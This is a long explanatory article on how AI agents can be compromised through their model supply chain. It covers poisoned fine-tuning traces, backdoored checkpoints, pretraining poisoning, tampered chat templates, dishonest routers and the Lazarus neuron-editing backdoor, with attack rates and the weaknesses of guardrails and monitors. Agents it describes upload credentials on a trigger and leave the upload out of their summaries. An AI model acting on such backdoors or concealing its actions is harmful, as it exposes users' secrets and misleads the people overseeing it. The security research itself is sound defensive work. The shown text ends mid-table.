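# Poisoned model updates and manipulated inference services as threats to AI agents

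## How an agent depends on a model that others supply

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. A program sends the model a task, carries out the actions named in the model's output, and sends back the results until the model returns a final answer. Few organisations that use agents train their own model. The rest download one or rent access over the internet, so outsiders control much of what determines the agent's next action. Anyone who can alter the model, the files that come with it or the service that delivers its answers can change what the agent does without changing the agent's program or its user's instructions.

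Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes an agent as a system that takes in its surroundings, keeps state over many turns, carries out plans toward a goal, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system by its parts, which are at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. Engineers often call that software the harness. The split between model and harness matters here because the two usually come from different places, and the harness acts on whatever the model returns.

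### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, a short program that checks whether other code gives the right result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a developer's own machine, handles such a request. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder, and the developer's request. It then sends the prompt to an inference service, a server that runs a model and returns its outputs. Software on the server turns the text into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model computes new tokens from these, and the server turns the new tokens back into text.

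The model returns either a message for the developer or a tool call, which is a structured output that names a tool and its arguments. A tool call might name the shell (the program that runs typed commands) and give the command that runs the tests as its argument. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

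ByteByteGo's newsletter article *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives a typical sequence for fixing a small bug: read several files, run the tests to see what fails, edit the code, run the tests again, fix a formatting error, and run the tests once more. That takes half a dozen calls or more, and Bolin notes that a single turn can involve hundreds. Codex also sends the accumulated history with each new request, shortening it when it grows too long. A response that someone altered early in the task can therefore remain in the input to later steps.

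### One tool call, from weights to execution

In the call that reruns the tests after the edit, the harness normally receives a shell command that only runs the tests. In a tampered run, the command also uploads a file of passwords from the developer's machine. The tests pass in both cases, and the developer may see only a message that the bug is fixed.

The extra instruction could have entered at many points in the model supply chain, which is everything that outside parties contribute between a model's training and the response an agent acts on.

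An attacker's earliest chance to tamper with a model is in its training data. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds. Training a large model takes so much text that developers collect it from all over the web. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their contents. Attackers can also tamper with later stages of training, since developers may gather example answers and ratings from large numbers of people. An attacker who plants examples that pair a certain situation with a certain command can shift the weights so that the model produces the command when the situation arises.

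The trained weights then go into a checkpoint, a saved copy that others can download. An attacker can change the model directly, without tampering with its training data, by training it further or editing its weights, and then publish the result. Further training by the person who downloads it may not undo the attack. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning (additional training for a particular use) and safety training.

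Many users run a modified version of the original checkpoint. They add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for one kind of work, or they run a compressed copy, which stores each number less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Volunteers and small companies make many of these files. An adapter can change the model's behaviour even when the checkpoint under it is authentic. A compressed copy is a new file, so users cannot verify it with the checksum (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) published for the original.

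A downloaded model usually comes with a chat template, a small program that turns the separate messages from user, model and tools into the exact text the model receives. A tampered template could insert a sentence telling the model to add the upload, even if the weights were exactly as their maker published them. Neither the developer nor the harness would have written that sentence. Commercial services do the same assembly out of sight. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server determines how the parts of a request are arranged into a prompt and controls the content of the system message, which has the highest priority.

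The inference server then loads the weights, applies the template and returns the output. Its operator can load another model, change the settings or edit the output before returning it. Codex works with any server that implements the same interface, and the developer chooses one with a line in a configuration file. This lets people run their own models, but it also makes the harness depend on the operator's honesty, because a correctly formatted reply does not show which model produced it.

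A router often sits between the harness and that server, forwarding the agent's requests to one or more model providers. Organisations that run their own usually call it a gateway. Routers save developers from managing separate accounts, but they have to read the traffic to do their job. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that encryption does not prevent this, because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider and handles the whole exchange in plain text. The router's operator can read the prompt, the results and any passwords they contain, and can replace the test command before passing it on. The agent cannot tell whether the response it receives is exactly what the provider sent.

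The last party is the provider, the company that offers the model as a service. It can replace the weights, the system message or the filters around the model without changing the model's name. Even when the provider means no harm, a developer who tuned an agent to the model's earlier behaviour ends up with an agent that behaves differently.

Hardly any deployment contains all of these links. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own machines has no outside router but must trust the checkpoint, the template and whoever compressed the weights. A programmer with a subscription never handles a model file and trusts the provider for everything. In each case, the harness receives a well-formed tool call. It can check whether the named tool exists and whether the developer has allowed such a command, but not where in the chain the command originated.

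The first cases below cover poisoned training data, edited weights and a malicious model update. The next cover dishonest routers, a compromised gateway and a design for protecting responses. The last cover services that swap the model and changes that providers themselves make.

### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, called the trigger, is met. NIST's glossary entry for *backdoor poisoning attack* describes a model that performs "an adversary-selected behaviour" when its input follows a particular pattern, which the glossary calls the *backdoor pattern*. In an image, the trigger might be a small square of white pixels. For a coding agent, it could be a phrase in the request, the name of a certain company in the source files, or a date. The payload is the action the attacker wants the agent to take, which in the running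 example is uploading the password file.

A backdoor is hard to find by testing because it stays inactive until its trigger appears. A buyer who tries the model on a thousand ordinary repair jobs sees only ordinary repairs. A delay between inserting an attack and activating it also helps the attacker. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, treats insertion and activation as separate stages, which may lie far apart and in different components. Chu makes the same point about attacks on agents in general, where weeks can pass between installing a payload and executing it.

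Researchers measure such attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attacked or triggered runs in which the agent takes the attacker's action. If the trigger is present in 100 runs and the agent uploads the file in 85 of them, the rate is 85%. The rate means little without the share of ordinary runs in which the agent takes the same action, since a backdoor that fires at random soon attracts attention. The rate also depends on what the researchers count as success, because a model may output the attacker's command in most runs while the harness blocks it or the command fails because the file is missing.

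A router's operator can tamper with a model's responses without putting a backdoor in the model. The operator can rewrite every response, or program the router to rewrite responses only under certain conditions.

### Malware, prompt injection and altered models

News reports and product descriptions often run together three kinds of attack that need different defences.

A model file can contain ordinary malware. Some file formats can carry program code along with the weights, and that code runs when a computer loads the file, before the model produces any output. It can therefore do damage regardless of what the model outputs or whether anyone builds an agent with it. A scanner that looks for code may find this malware. NIST says that scanning model files can help with some supply-chain risks, but that finding a poisoned model requires new methods. A backdoor in the weights is made up of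 numbers like the rest of the weights, so a file that contains one can pass a malware scan.

Prompt injection reaches an agent through text it reads while working. For example, an attacker might leave a comment in a source file saying that whoever repairs the test should also upload the passwords. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as NIST points out, so the model may treat the comment as an instruction. The attacker changes neither the model's weights nor the delivery of its response. The remedies are to filter what the agent reads, train the model to ignore such text, and restrict what the agent can do afterwards.

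An agent can receive a harmful command even when the text it reads, such as the developer's request and the source files, contains nothing malicious. The command comes from altered model weights or from someone who rewrote the model's response in transit, so a filter on incoming documents cannot detect it.

Some attacks fit more than one category. An attacker can set off a backdoor by placing a trigger in harmless-looking text on a web page. A tampered chat template acts much like prompt injection, except that the hostile sentence comes from a component the user installed on purpose. Truong-Le and colleagues classify such mixtures by the mechanism that decides the outcome, so an implanted behaviour that waits for a trigger counts as a backdoor even if its effect is to misuse a tool. NIST's documents differ on how to classify data poisoning. Its request for information groups data poisoning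 with prompt injection, as attacks that use hostile data, and lists deliberately backdoored models separately. In its announcement of the same request, NIST counts a model trained on poisoned data as an insecure model. The announcement's grouping is more useful to someone who runs an agent, because by the time the agent starts work, the poisoned documents are gone and the agent is running on a model whose weights have been altered.

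*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the launch post for a software-security project's list of risks, lists supply-chain compromise as ASI04, "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". As quoted in *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten* (Cox, 2026), the entry covers third-party components that "may be malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit", including model weights and update channels.

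### Why agents raise the stakes

If someone tampers with a chatbot, a person still has to believe its bad answer and act on it, but an agent's harness may execute the output within a second, before anyone reads it.

The damage an attacker can do depends on what the agent can access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, ties the level of risk directly to the agent's privileges. In one of its scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses that access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. An attacker who controlled the model's responses instead of a tool would have the same access.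 Coding agents are especially exposed because, as Xie and colleagues observe, their tools run on the developer's machine, so a command from the model carries the developer's own authority. Restrictions also may not cover every tool. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex, which limits the files and network connections a command can use, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

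The number of calls matters too. Suppose that someone alters one call in every 1,000, each independently of the others, and that a task takes 200 calls. The chance that any given call is intact is 0.999, and the chance that all 200 are intact is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.82. So the chance of at least one altered call is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18,

or about 18%. Over ten such tasks it rises to about 86%. Even if only one call in 10,000 is altered, a single task still carries a risk of about 2%.

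The weak assumption in this calculation is that calls are altered independently. An attacker who alters every call in only one task out of 1,000 tampers with the same share of calls overall but affects only 0.1% of tasks. Backdoors are closer to this pattern because they activate when a trigger is present. For a developer whose project contains the trigger, the attack success rate is a better guide to the risk than the average over all users. Some altered calls do no harm because they fail or a permission check stops them, but the attacker may need only one to succeed. For example, an attacker who obtains a password through one call still has it even if the other 199 calls were unaltered.

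These considerations favour a defence that works without knowing which link has failed. NIST recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that attacker-controlled outputs can do less harm. The Australian agency and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Few coding agents would meet that standard, since they usually have to run commands and change important files.

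## Backdoors planted through fine-tuning data and base models

A general-purpose model often makes a poor agent until developers train it further on traces, which record what an agent observed at each step and what it did next. Developers download these traces, buy them, or collect them by letting a stronger "teacher" model work through tasks unsupervised. An attacker who slips bad examples into the traces can plant a backdoor. In *Malice in Agentland*, ServiceNow researchers Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of doing this. They produced agents that leaked a user's data almost every time the backdoor's trigger appeared and otherwise carried on with their tasks.

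### The backdoored policy and three ways to create it

The ServiceNow researchers treat an agent as a policy, written π, which takes an observation o and gives a probability for each possible action. An observation can be a web page, a tool's output or a user's message. If θ′ stands for the weights after training and t for the trigger, the attacker wants a policy such that

π_θ′(o) = π†(o) if o contains t, and π*(o) otherwise.

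Here π* is the policy that carries out the user's task, and π† is the one that takes the attacker's action with high probability. Since o covers everything the agent reads, the attacker can put the trigger on a web page without contacting the user. In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin describe a product manager whose agent is drafting a confidential strategy memo. While researching a competitor, the agent opens a blog page containing the trigger, a hidden, harmless-looking paragraph. The agent sends the manager's whole prompt to the attacker's server and then finishes the memo.

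The most direct way to create such a policy is to poison the traces. The attacker poses as a data supplier and provides traces in which the malicious action follows an observation containing the trigger. The rest of each trace can be ordinary, competent work.

Alternatively, the attacker publishes a base model that already has the backdoor, and a developer downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data. The Lazarus attack, described later, plants the backdoor by editing the model's weights. It is an open question whether the developer's fine-tuning removes the backdoor.

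In the third and newest route, the attacker has no access to the dataset and controls only a web page or tool that the teacher will come across while collecting traces. The attacker hides a prompt injection there, instructing the teacher to take the malicious action. If the teacher obeys and still completes its task, the collection software saves the trace as a good example, and the student model learns the malicious action as a lasting behavior.

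In all three cases the attacker has to know which actions the harness accepts, since a malformed tool call would fail. That information is usually public. The attacker does not need to know the developer's training settings.

### Attack and task success

Boisvert and colleagues used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves a simulated customer by calling tools, for example to change an order. The researchers used 115 retail and 25 airline test tasks and ran each experiment three times. In WebArena, an agent works through websites. They used a subset of 165 tasks and ran each experiment twice. The main models were small, downloadable versions of Qwen 2.5 (3 or 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The payload was a tool call that sent the customer's details or the user's goal to the attacker's server.

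The table gives Boisvert and colleagues' main results. The "before" figures are for the same model without any fine-tuning.

| Entry point | Benchmark and model | Poisoned share of training data | Task success before → after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces | τ-Bench retail, Qwen 7B | 5% | 22.6% → 35.4% | 99.7% |
| Poisoned traces | WebArena, Qwen 7B | 25% | 0.6% → 17.0% | 100% |
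| Backdoored base model | τ-Bench airline, Qwen 7B | 50%, followed by 1,000 clean samples | 12.0% → 17.3% | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | τ-Bench retail, Qwen 7B | 5% | 22.6% → 43.8% | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | WebArena, Llama 8B | 2.3% | 0.6% → 16.3% | 91.7% |

A developer would prefer the poisoned model to the original in every comparison reported. Boisvert and colleagues also conclude that models trained on poisoned traces match cleanly fine-tuned ones, but their figures support this less well. On τ-Bench retail, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.7% after clean fine-tuning, while its three poisoned versions scored between 35.4% and 39.1%. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.8% after clean fine-tuning and between 29.6% and 34.5% after poisoned fine-tuning. Chance could explain most of these gaps individually, but the cleanly fine-tuned model scored higher in all six comparisons.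 This difference hardly helps the victim, who has no cleanly fine-tuned version to compare with the poisoned one.

The trigger in the poisoned-environment attack was the prompt injection itself, which an agent may follow even without poisoning. In the researchers' tests, the injection succeeded in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks without poisoning. Training on the poisoned traces raised those rates to 100% and 91.7%. The attack therefore made the agent far more likely to follow one particular injection, which is a weaker result than a backdoor with an innocent-looking trigger.

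Attack success also depended on the trigger and payload. In the WebArena experiments with 5% poisoned data, a trigger of about 100 tokens written in ordinary prose worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time. When the payload sent the agent to the attacker's website instead of leaking data, attack success was 69% and task success fell to 5% because the agent abandoned its task. Leaking data suits a backdoor better because the agent can still complete its task. However, it requires an outbound connection, and the researchers had to give the web agent an action for calling outside services. An agent with no outbound connection could not have leaked the data, although it might still delete data or change permissions.

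Coding agents can usually run shell commands, which gives a backdoor a way to act. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on the victim's machine. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month that shares three authors with the post, measures an attack of this kind. Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen 3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, so that a trigger in a tool's result would set off one of three payloads: deleting the agent's working folder, leaking every command the user later typed, or opening the machine to remote control.

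When there were half as many poisoned traces as clean ones, the attack success rate ranged from 84% to 95% on five open-source projects not used in training. The backdoor also worked in other harnesses, so an attacker who publishes a checkpoint does not need to know exactly which one the victim will use. For the smaller model, one payload succeeded in 97% of runs in Claude Code, where the researchers had recorded the traces, 74% in Pi and 37% in Codex. Syros and colleagues attribute the drop in Codex to its different format for shell commands.

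The attacker need not deliver a trigger either. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used the date as the trigger. They trained Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on pairs of software-engineering conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical, except that the poisoned one carried a 2026 date and contained an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. The finished agent behaved normally before 2026. Once the system date reached 2026, it still made the call the user needed but nearly always uploaded the credentials too. The upload occurred on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others.

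With randomness in the model's output switched off, none of the agent's replies mentioned the upload. The omission came from the poisoned training conversations, which kept the replies from their clean versions and so left the upload out. When the researchers showed the original model the same upload and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. A user who has stopped reviewing individual commands and reads the agent's summary instead would not learn about the upload.

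### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues found that fine-tuning backdoored models on clean data did not remove the backdoor. This would be the simplest remedy, since developers do further training anyway. For τ-Bench, they used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 samples, mostly general examples of tool use with a few from the airline setting, and attack success stayed above 90%. For WebArena, they used the original poisoned dataset with the malicious samples removed, and attack success stayed at 100%.

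The models were heavily poisoned, at rates of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. The clean τ-Bench training was also fairly gentle, with two passes over the data at one-tenth of the original learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. More aggressive training might work better, although training an adapter at the original rate left attack success at 100%. Unsuitable data also doesn't easily explain the WebArena result.

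The likely reason is that clean data do not contain the trigger. If no training example shows the right behaviour after the trigger, training does little to weaken the association between trigger and payload.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour the attempts at a task that score well, has the same gap. Boisvert and colleagues applied it to the 5% τ-Bench model, using 200 clean retail tasks and a reward that depended only on whether the agent completed the task. After three passes, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success was almost unchanged, going from 99.7% to 99.6%. Even if the trigger had appeared, this reward would not have penalised an agent that leaked the data and then completed the task.

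Reinforcement learning is even useful to an attacker who publishes a checkpoint. Planting the backdoor lowered the score of Syros and colleagues' smaller model on a test of terminal work from 31.0% to 24.1%. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised it to 35.6%, above its original score, while attack success rose slightly from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model recovered less well. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was still 47.3% after 22 steps. It comes close to its original score only when runs that hit the time limit are excluded. A careful buyer might notice that loss but would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

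Safety training has not reliably removed backdoors either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which a range of methods failed to remove them.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's development, in which it learns to predict text. A backdoor planted there faces the hardest test of persistence, because it must survive all the later training that turns the model into an agent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by poisoning only the pretraining data. They trained Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through ordinary fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning. The payload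 was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the script at any time.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned data. The first was invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The second was ordinary-looking documents, such as manuals and change logs, which stated as fact that the command belonged with the trigger. The documents worked much better. With a trigger that can occur naturally, a file path containing a certain company's name, they produced an attack success rate of 92.7% on the largest model after all the clean training, against 3.2% for the conversations. The researchers suggest that later training overwrites a learned pattern of reply more easily than a learned belief, though this remains a hypothesis. The result is worrying in practice because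 documents in plain prose are also harder to filter out.

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor effective instead of removing it. Right after pretraining, the attack rarely worked because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which agents operate. After fine-tuning taught it the format, attack success reached 92.0% and changed little through the remaining stages. The finished models did as well as unpoisoned ones on capability tests and rarely produced the command without the trigger.

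### Whether the experiments overstate the danger

Readers could fairly object that half the training data is a large share to poison and that a model with 4 billion parameters is small. How much these objections matter depends on who the attacker is.

Someone who trains and publishes a model chooses all of its training data, so a 50% poison rate is no obstacle. The small size of the models is not very reassuring either, because these are the models that people can run on their own machines.

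It has more force against an attacker who can contribute only part of someone else's dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that a larger dataset does not dilute the poison, because the number of poisoned documents predicted success rather than their share of the data. According to Pallakonda and colleagues' summary of that work, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model useless when the trigger appears, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

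Souly and colleagues did not test agents, so Pallakonda and colleagues studied the same question for their hidden tool call. In 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately and counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90%, even when those examples made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Adding clean data did not prevent installation but did keep the backdoor hidden, because when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor tended to fire without the trigger as well. Near the threshold number of poisoned examples, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point, and whose training looked almost identical, ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

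The number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the fine-tuning data, but the number needed varies between experiments. Boisvert and colleagues reached 97.1% attack success on τ-Bench with 100 poisoned samples alongside 4,000 clean ones, but only 1% with 80 and none with 40. On WebArena, they reached 99.1% with 454 poisoned samples, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. Syros and colleagues had no success on unfamiliar projects at poison rates up to 10%, or about 240 traces, but reached between 33% and 63% at a rate of 25%, or roughly 600 traces.

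The difference is probably due partly to the tests. The low τ-Bench numbers come from an agent tested in the same retail setting it had trained in. Syros and colleagues' attacks also worked far better on familiar tasks, with at least 86% success at the 25% rate. When Boisvert and colleagues moved agents with 5% poison from retail to airline tasks, attack success was 82% for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 1% for the 3-billion one. A backdoor can therefore look much more dependable in a test close to the training data than it would be on an unfamiliar project. The training methods also differed, since the ServiceNow group retrained all the weights and the other two groups trained only adapters.

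In tests so far, larger models have been no safer from these attacks than smaller ones. With 5% poison on τ-Bench, attack success was 47% at 3 billion parameters and 99.7% at 7, 14 and 32 billion. Hu and colleagues also found that attack success rose with size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% across their three models, while Syros and colleagues saw no consistent trend between 4 and 9 billion. The biggest commercial models are far larger than any of these, so extending the trend to them is a guess.

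The objection is strongest for pretraining, where an outsider's share of the data would be tiny. When Hu and colleagues lowered the poison rate for their largest model to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, using a rare string as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Their measure also favors the attacker, because it counts a success if any of 32 tries at a prompt contains the command. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^32, so a rate of 92.7% is compatible with a p of only about 8%. They defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times. That is reasonable for a file path on a company's own machines, but it makes the 92.7% not comparable with the 99.7% from τ-Bench.

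These rates also don't measure a particular user's chance of being attacked, which depends on how often the trigger appears and how many people install the model. The rates come from laboratory experiments. Malicious model files found in use are a separate kind of evidence, which a later section covers.

### Guardrails, weight checks and monitors

A developer could try to filter out poisoned data before training. Boisvert and colleagues tested this by running their datasets through four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content. None caught more than 8% of the malicious samples in the poisoned traces on either benchmark. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 51.8% of the harmless τ-Bench samples, because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers that are routine in customer service.

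ServiceNow's AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the traces from the poisoned environment on WebArena without a false alarm, but only 9.7% on τ-Bench, although these traces should have been easier to detect because they contain an open prompt injection. The WebArena detection rate would still leave about 380 poisoned samples in the dataset, more than the 225 that first had an effect in the poisoned-trace experiment but fewer than the 454 that made the attack reliable.

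Guardrails that monitored the agent as it ran did little better. Two of them left attack success at 100% on τ-Bench and reduced it only to about 94% and 95% on WebArena. Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the guardrails judging each input and output in isolation. Sending a customer's details to another system may be part of the task, which can be determined only from the user's request and the agent's earlier steps.

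They also tried a detector called Watch the Weights, which subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to find the main directions in which training moved them. It measures how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with those directions on normal tasks, then flags anything outside the normal range. The detector flagged every attacked task, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena ones. These false alarms occurred because the samples used to set the normal range differed too much from the agent's real work.

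Pallakonda and colleagues had more success with a monitor that inspects each tool call before the harness executes it. A small, fast classifier rates the call. If it rates the call critical, a larger model checks the conversation to see whether the user's request justifies it. Together they caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. The combined check took about half a second per call on average.

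This is consistent with the ServiceNow results, because the second model uses context that the failed guardrails did not use, and a shell command that uploads credentials stands out more than a customer-service tool handling customer data. Every malicious call in the test was also the same command, so the perfect score shows only that the monitor recognises one payload in many settings. At a false-alarm rate of 1.73%, an agent that makes 200 legitimate calls in a task would trigger three or four false alarms. That may be tolerable if the harness merely asks for approval, though people who see many needless warnings tend to click through them.

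Someone who has the weights can look for the backdoor before using the model. Pallakonda and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and gave the poisoned models ordinary requests without the trigger. At the highest setting, the malicious call appeared in 2% to 4% of cases, while a model trained only on the clean conversations never produced it. They recognised the call because they knew what it looked like; a real defender would need a classifier to spot it, which they did not test. They also found that poisoned training moved the weights further from the base model than clean training did, 2.2 times as far for the smaller model and about 1.5 times as far for the larger. That comparison requires a clean model trained with the same recipe as the suspect model. A large model-sharing site could perhaps have the resources to train one, but the publisher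 may lie about the recipe.

A model's written reasoning can also reveal the backdoor. Syros and colleagues had to train their models to acknowledge the trigger in the reasoning that precedes an action. Without this training, attack success on unfamiliar projects dropped to 1% or zero. A monitor that reads the reasoning would have a good chance of noticing the acknowledgement. However, attackers may not need it for long, since Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked entirely harmless.

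Standard benchmarks do not detect these backdoors. Pallakonda and colleagues could not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones on four tests of truthfulness, bias and safety, because the tests never supplied the trigger. A trigger can also be the presence of a particular tool, so tests in a plain chat window may miss the backdoor.

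## Lazarus: a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons

Planting a backdoor through training usually takes hundreds of poisoned examples and enough computing power to retrain at least part of a model. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that an attacker can avoid most of that work with a method they call Lazarus. They took finished checkpoints and rewrote fewer than ten neurons in each. When a chosen trigger appeared in the agent's input text, the edited model output a command the researchers had picked in advance. Otherwise, it behaved almost exactly as before.

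In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, came up with the central idea on its own. It worked out that an attacker could rewrite idle neurons one at a time and chain them to produce a command. The researchers told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, and spent the following months formalising the method, testing it on more models and building defences. Microsoft says it has not seen any attacker use the technique, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026).

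To use Lazarus, an attacker only needs to change the checkpoint before someone deploys it. The attacker does not need control over the harness, the system prompt or the victim's machine.

### What one neuron contributes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model compares this vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and gives closer matches a higher probability of coming next.

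Lazarus edits the last feed-forward layer, the final part of the network that processes each position's vector separately. In many current models this layer is gated. If h is the incoming vector, the layer computes

MLP(h) = Σₙ aₙ(h) dₙ, where aₙ(h) = silu(gₙ · h) × (uₙ · h).

Each term in the sum is one neuron's contribution. A neuron has three sets of weights: the gate weights gₙ, the up weights uₙ and the down weights dₙ. The product gₙ · h is large and positive when the incoming vector h lines up with the gate weights, and negative when the two point in opposing directions. The function silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For example, silu(10) is about 10, while silu(−10) is about −0.0005. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron contributes anything. The activation aₙ(h) sets the strength of the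 contribution, and the down weights set its direction, which makes some tokens more likely and others less.

Some neurons contribute almost nothing on ordinary text, and Zeng and colleagues call these dormant. To test for dormancy, they forced the gates of a group of neurons to zero and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A neuron with small weights is not necessarily dormant by this test. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which measures dormancy by the size of the weights, gives the same warning about its own measure.

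Dormant neurons were plentiful. In two of the three models tested, silencing 128 of them at once left the average divergence below 0.001. By a standard inequality, this means the probability of any next token shifts by at most about 2.2 percentage points on average. The last feed-forward layer of the smallest model has more than 12,000 neurons, so finding seven to overwrite is easy.

### From a silent neuron to a command

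The attack replaces a dormant neuron's gate, up and down weights. The new gate weights produce a positive number when the trigger is in the text and a strongly negative one when it is not. The up weights keep the activation positive when the gate value is positive, and the down weights point towards one chosen token. On ordinary text the neuron stays as inactive as before. When the trigger appears, the neuron raises the chosen token's score above that of every other token. No later layer can counteract this, because only a rescaling step and the comparison with the vocabulary follow.

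A single neuron can respond to a word that appeared many lines earlier because, by the last layer, the rest of the network has gathered information from the whole text into the vector h. Zeng and colleagues checked this with linear classifiers, which separate two groups with a flat boundary, much as a gate does. The classifiers distinguished triggered from trigger-free text with over 96% accuracy in all three models. Where the trigger was a string that came up during the work, part of that accuracy came from the surrounding text, since classifiers did better than chance even on text that stopped just before the trigger.

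Each neuron produces one token, so a command of P tokens takes about P neurons. The first neuron's gate opens when the trigger is present and the command has not yet begun. Adding the first token to the text changes the vector h, which shuts the first gate and opens the second. This repeats token by token until the command is complete.

Zeng and colleagues prove that editing P neurons is enough to produce a command of P tokens if a flat boundary separates each step of the command from the other steps and from ordinary text. They also prove that, on the ordinary text the attacker included when designing the edit, the model's probabilities shift on average by at most √(κ/2) + ε. Here κ is the measured divergence from silencing the chosen neurons, and the attacker can make ε as small as desired. The bound doesn't cover other text, and a user's work may look quite different from the text the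 attacker included.

An attacker can fit a command that downloads and runs a script into a handful of tokens. The script can be any length, so the size of the edit hardly limits the damage.

### Results on three models

The researchers tested Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a small model specialised for command-line work, and two larger general-purpose models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. The trigger was a phrase in the user's request in some experiments, and in others a string that appeared later in the model's own text or in a tool's output. The payload was a harmless command that prints a marker.

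The table gives Zeng and colleagues' results for triggers that came up during the work. Leakage is the share of trigger-free runs in which the model produced the payload.

| Model | Neurons edited | Example runs used | Attack success | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% |
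| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% |

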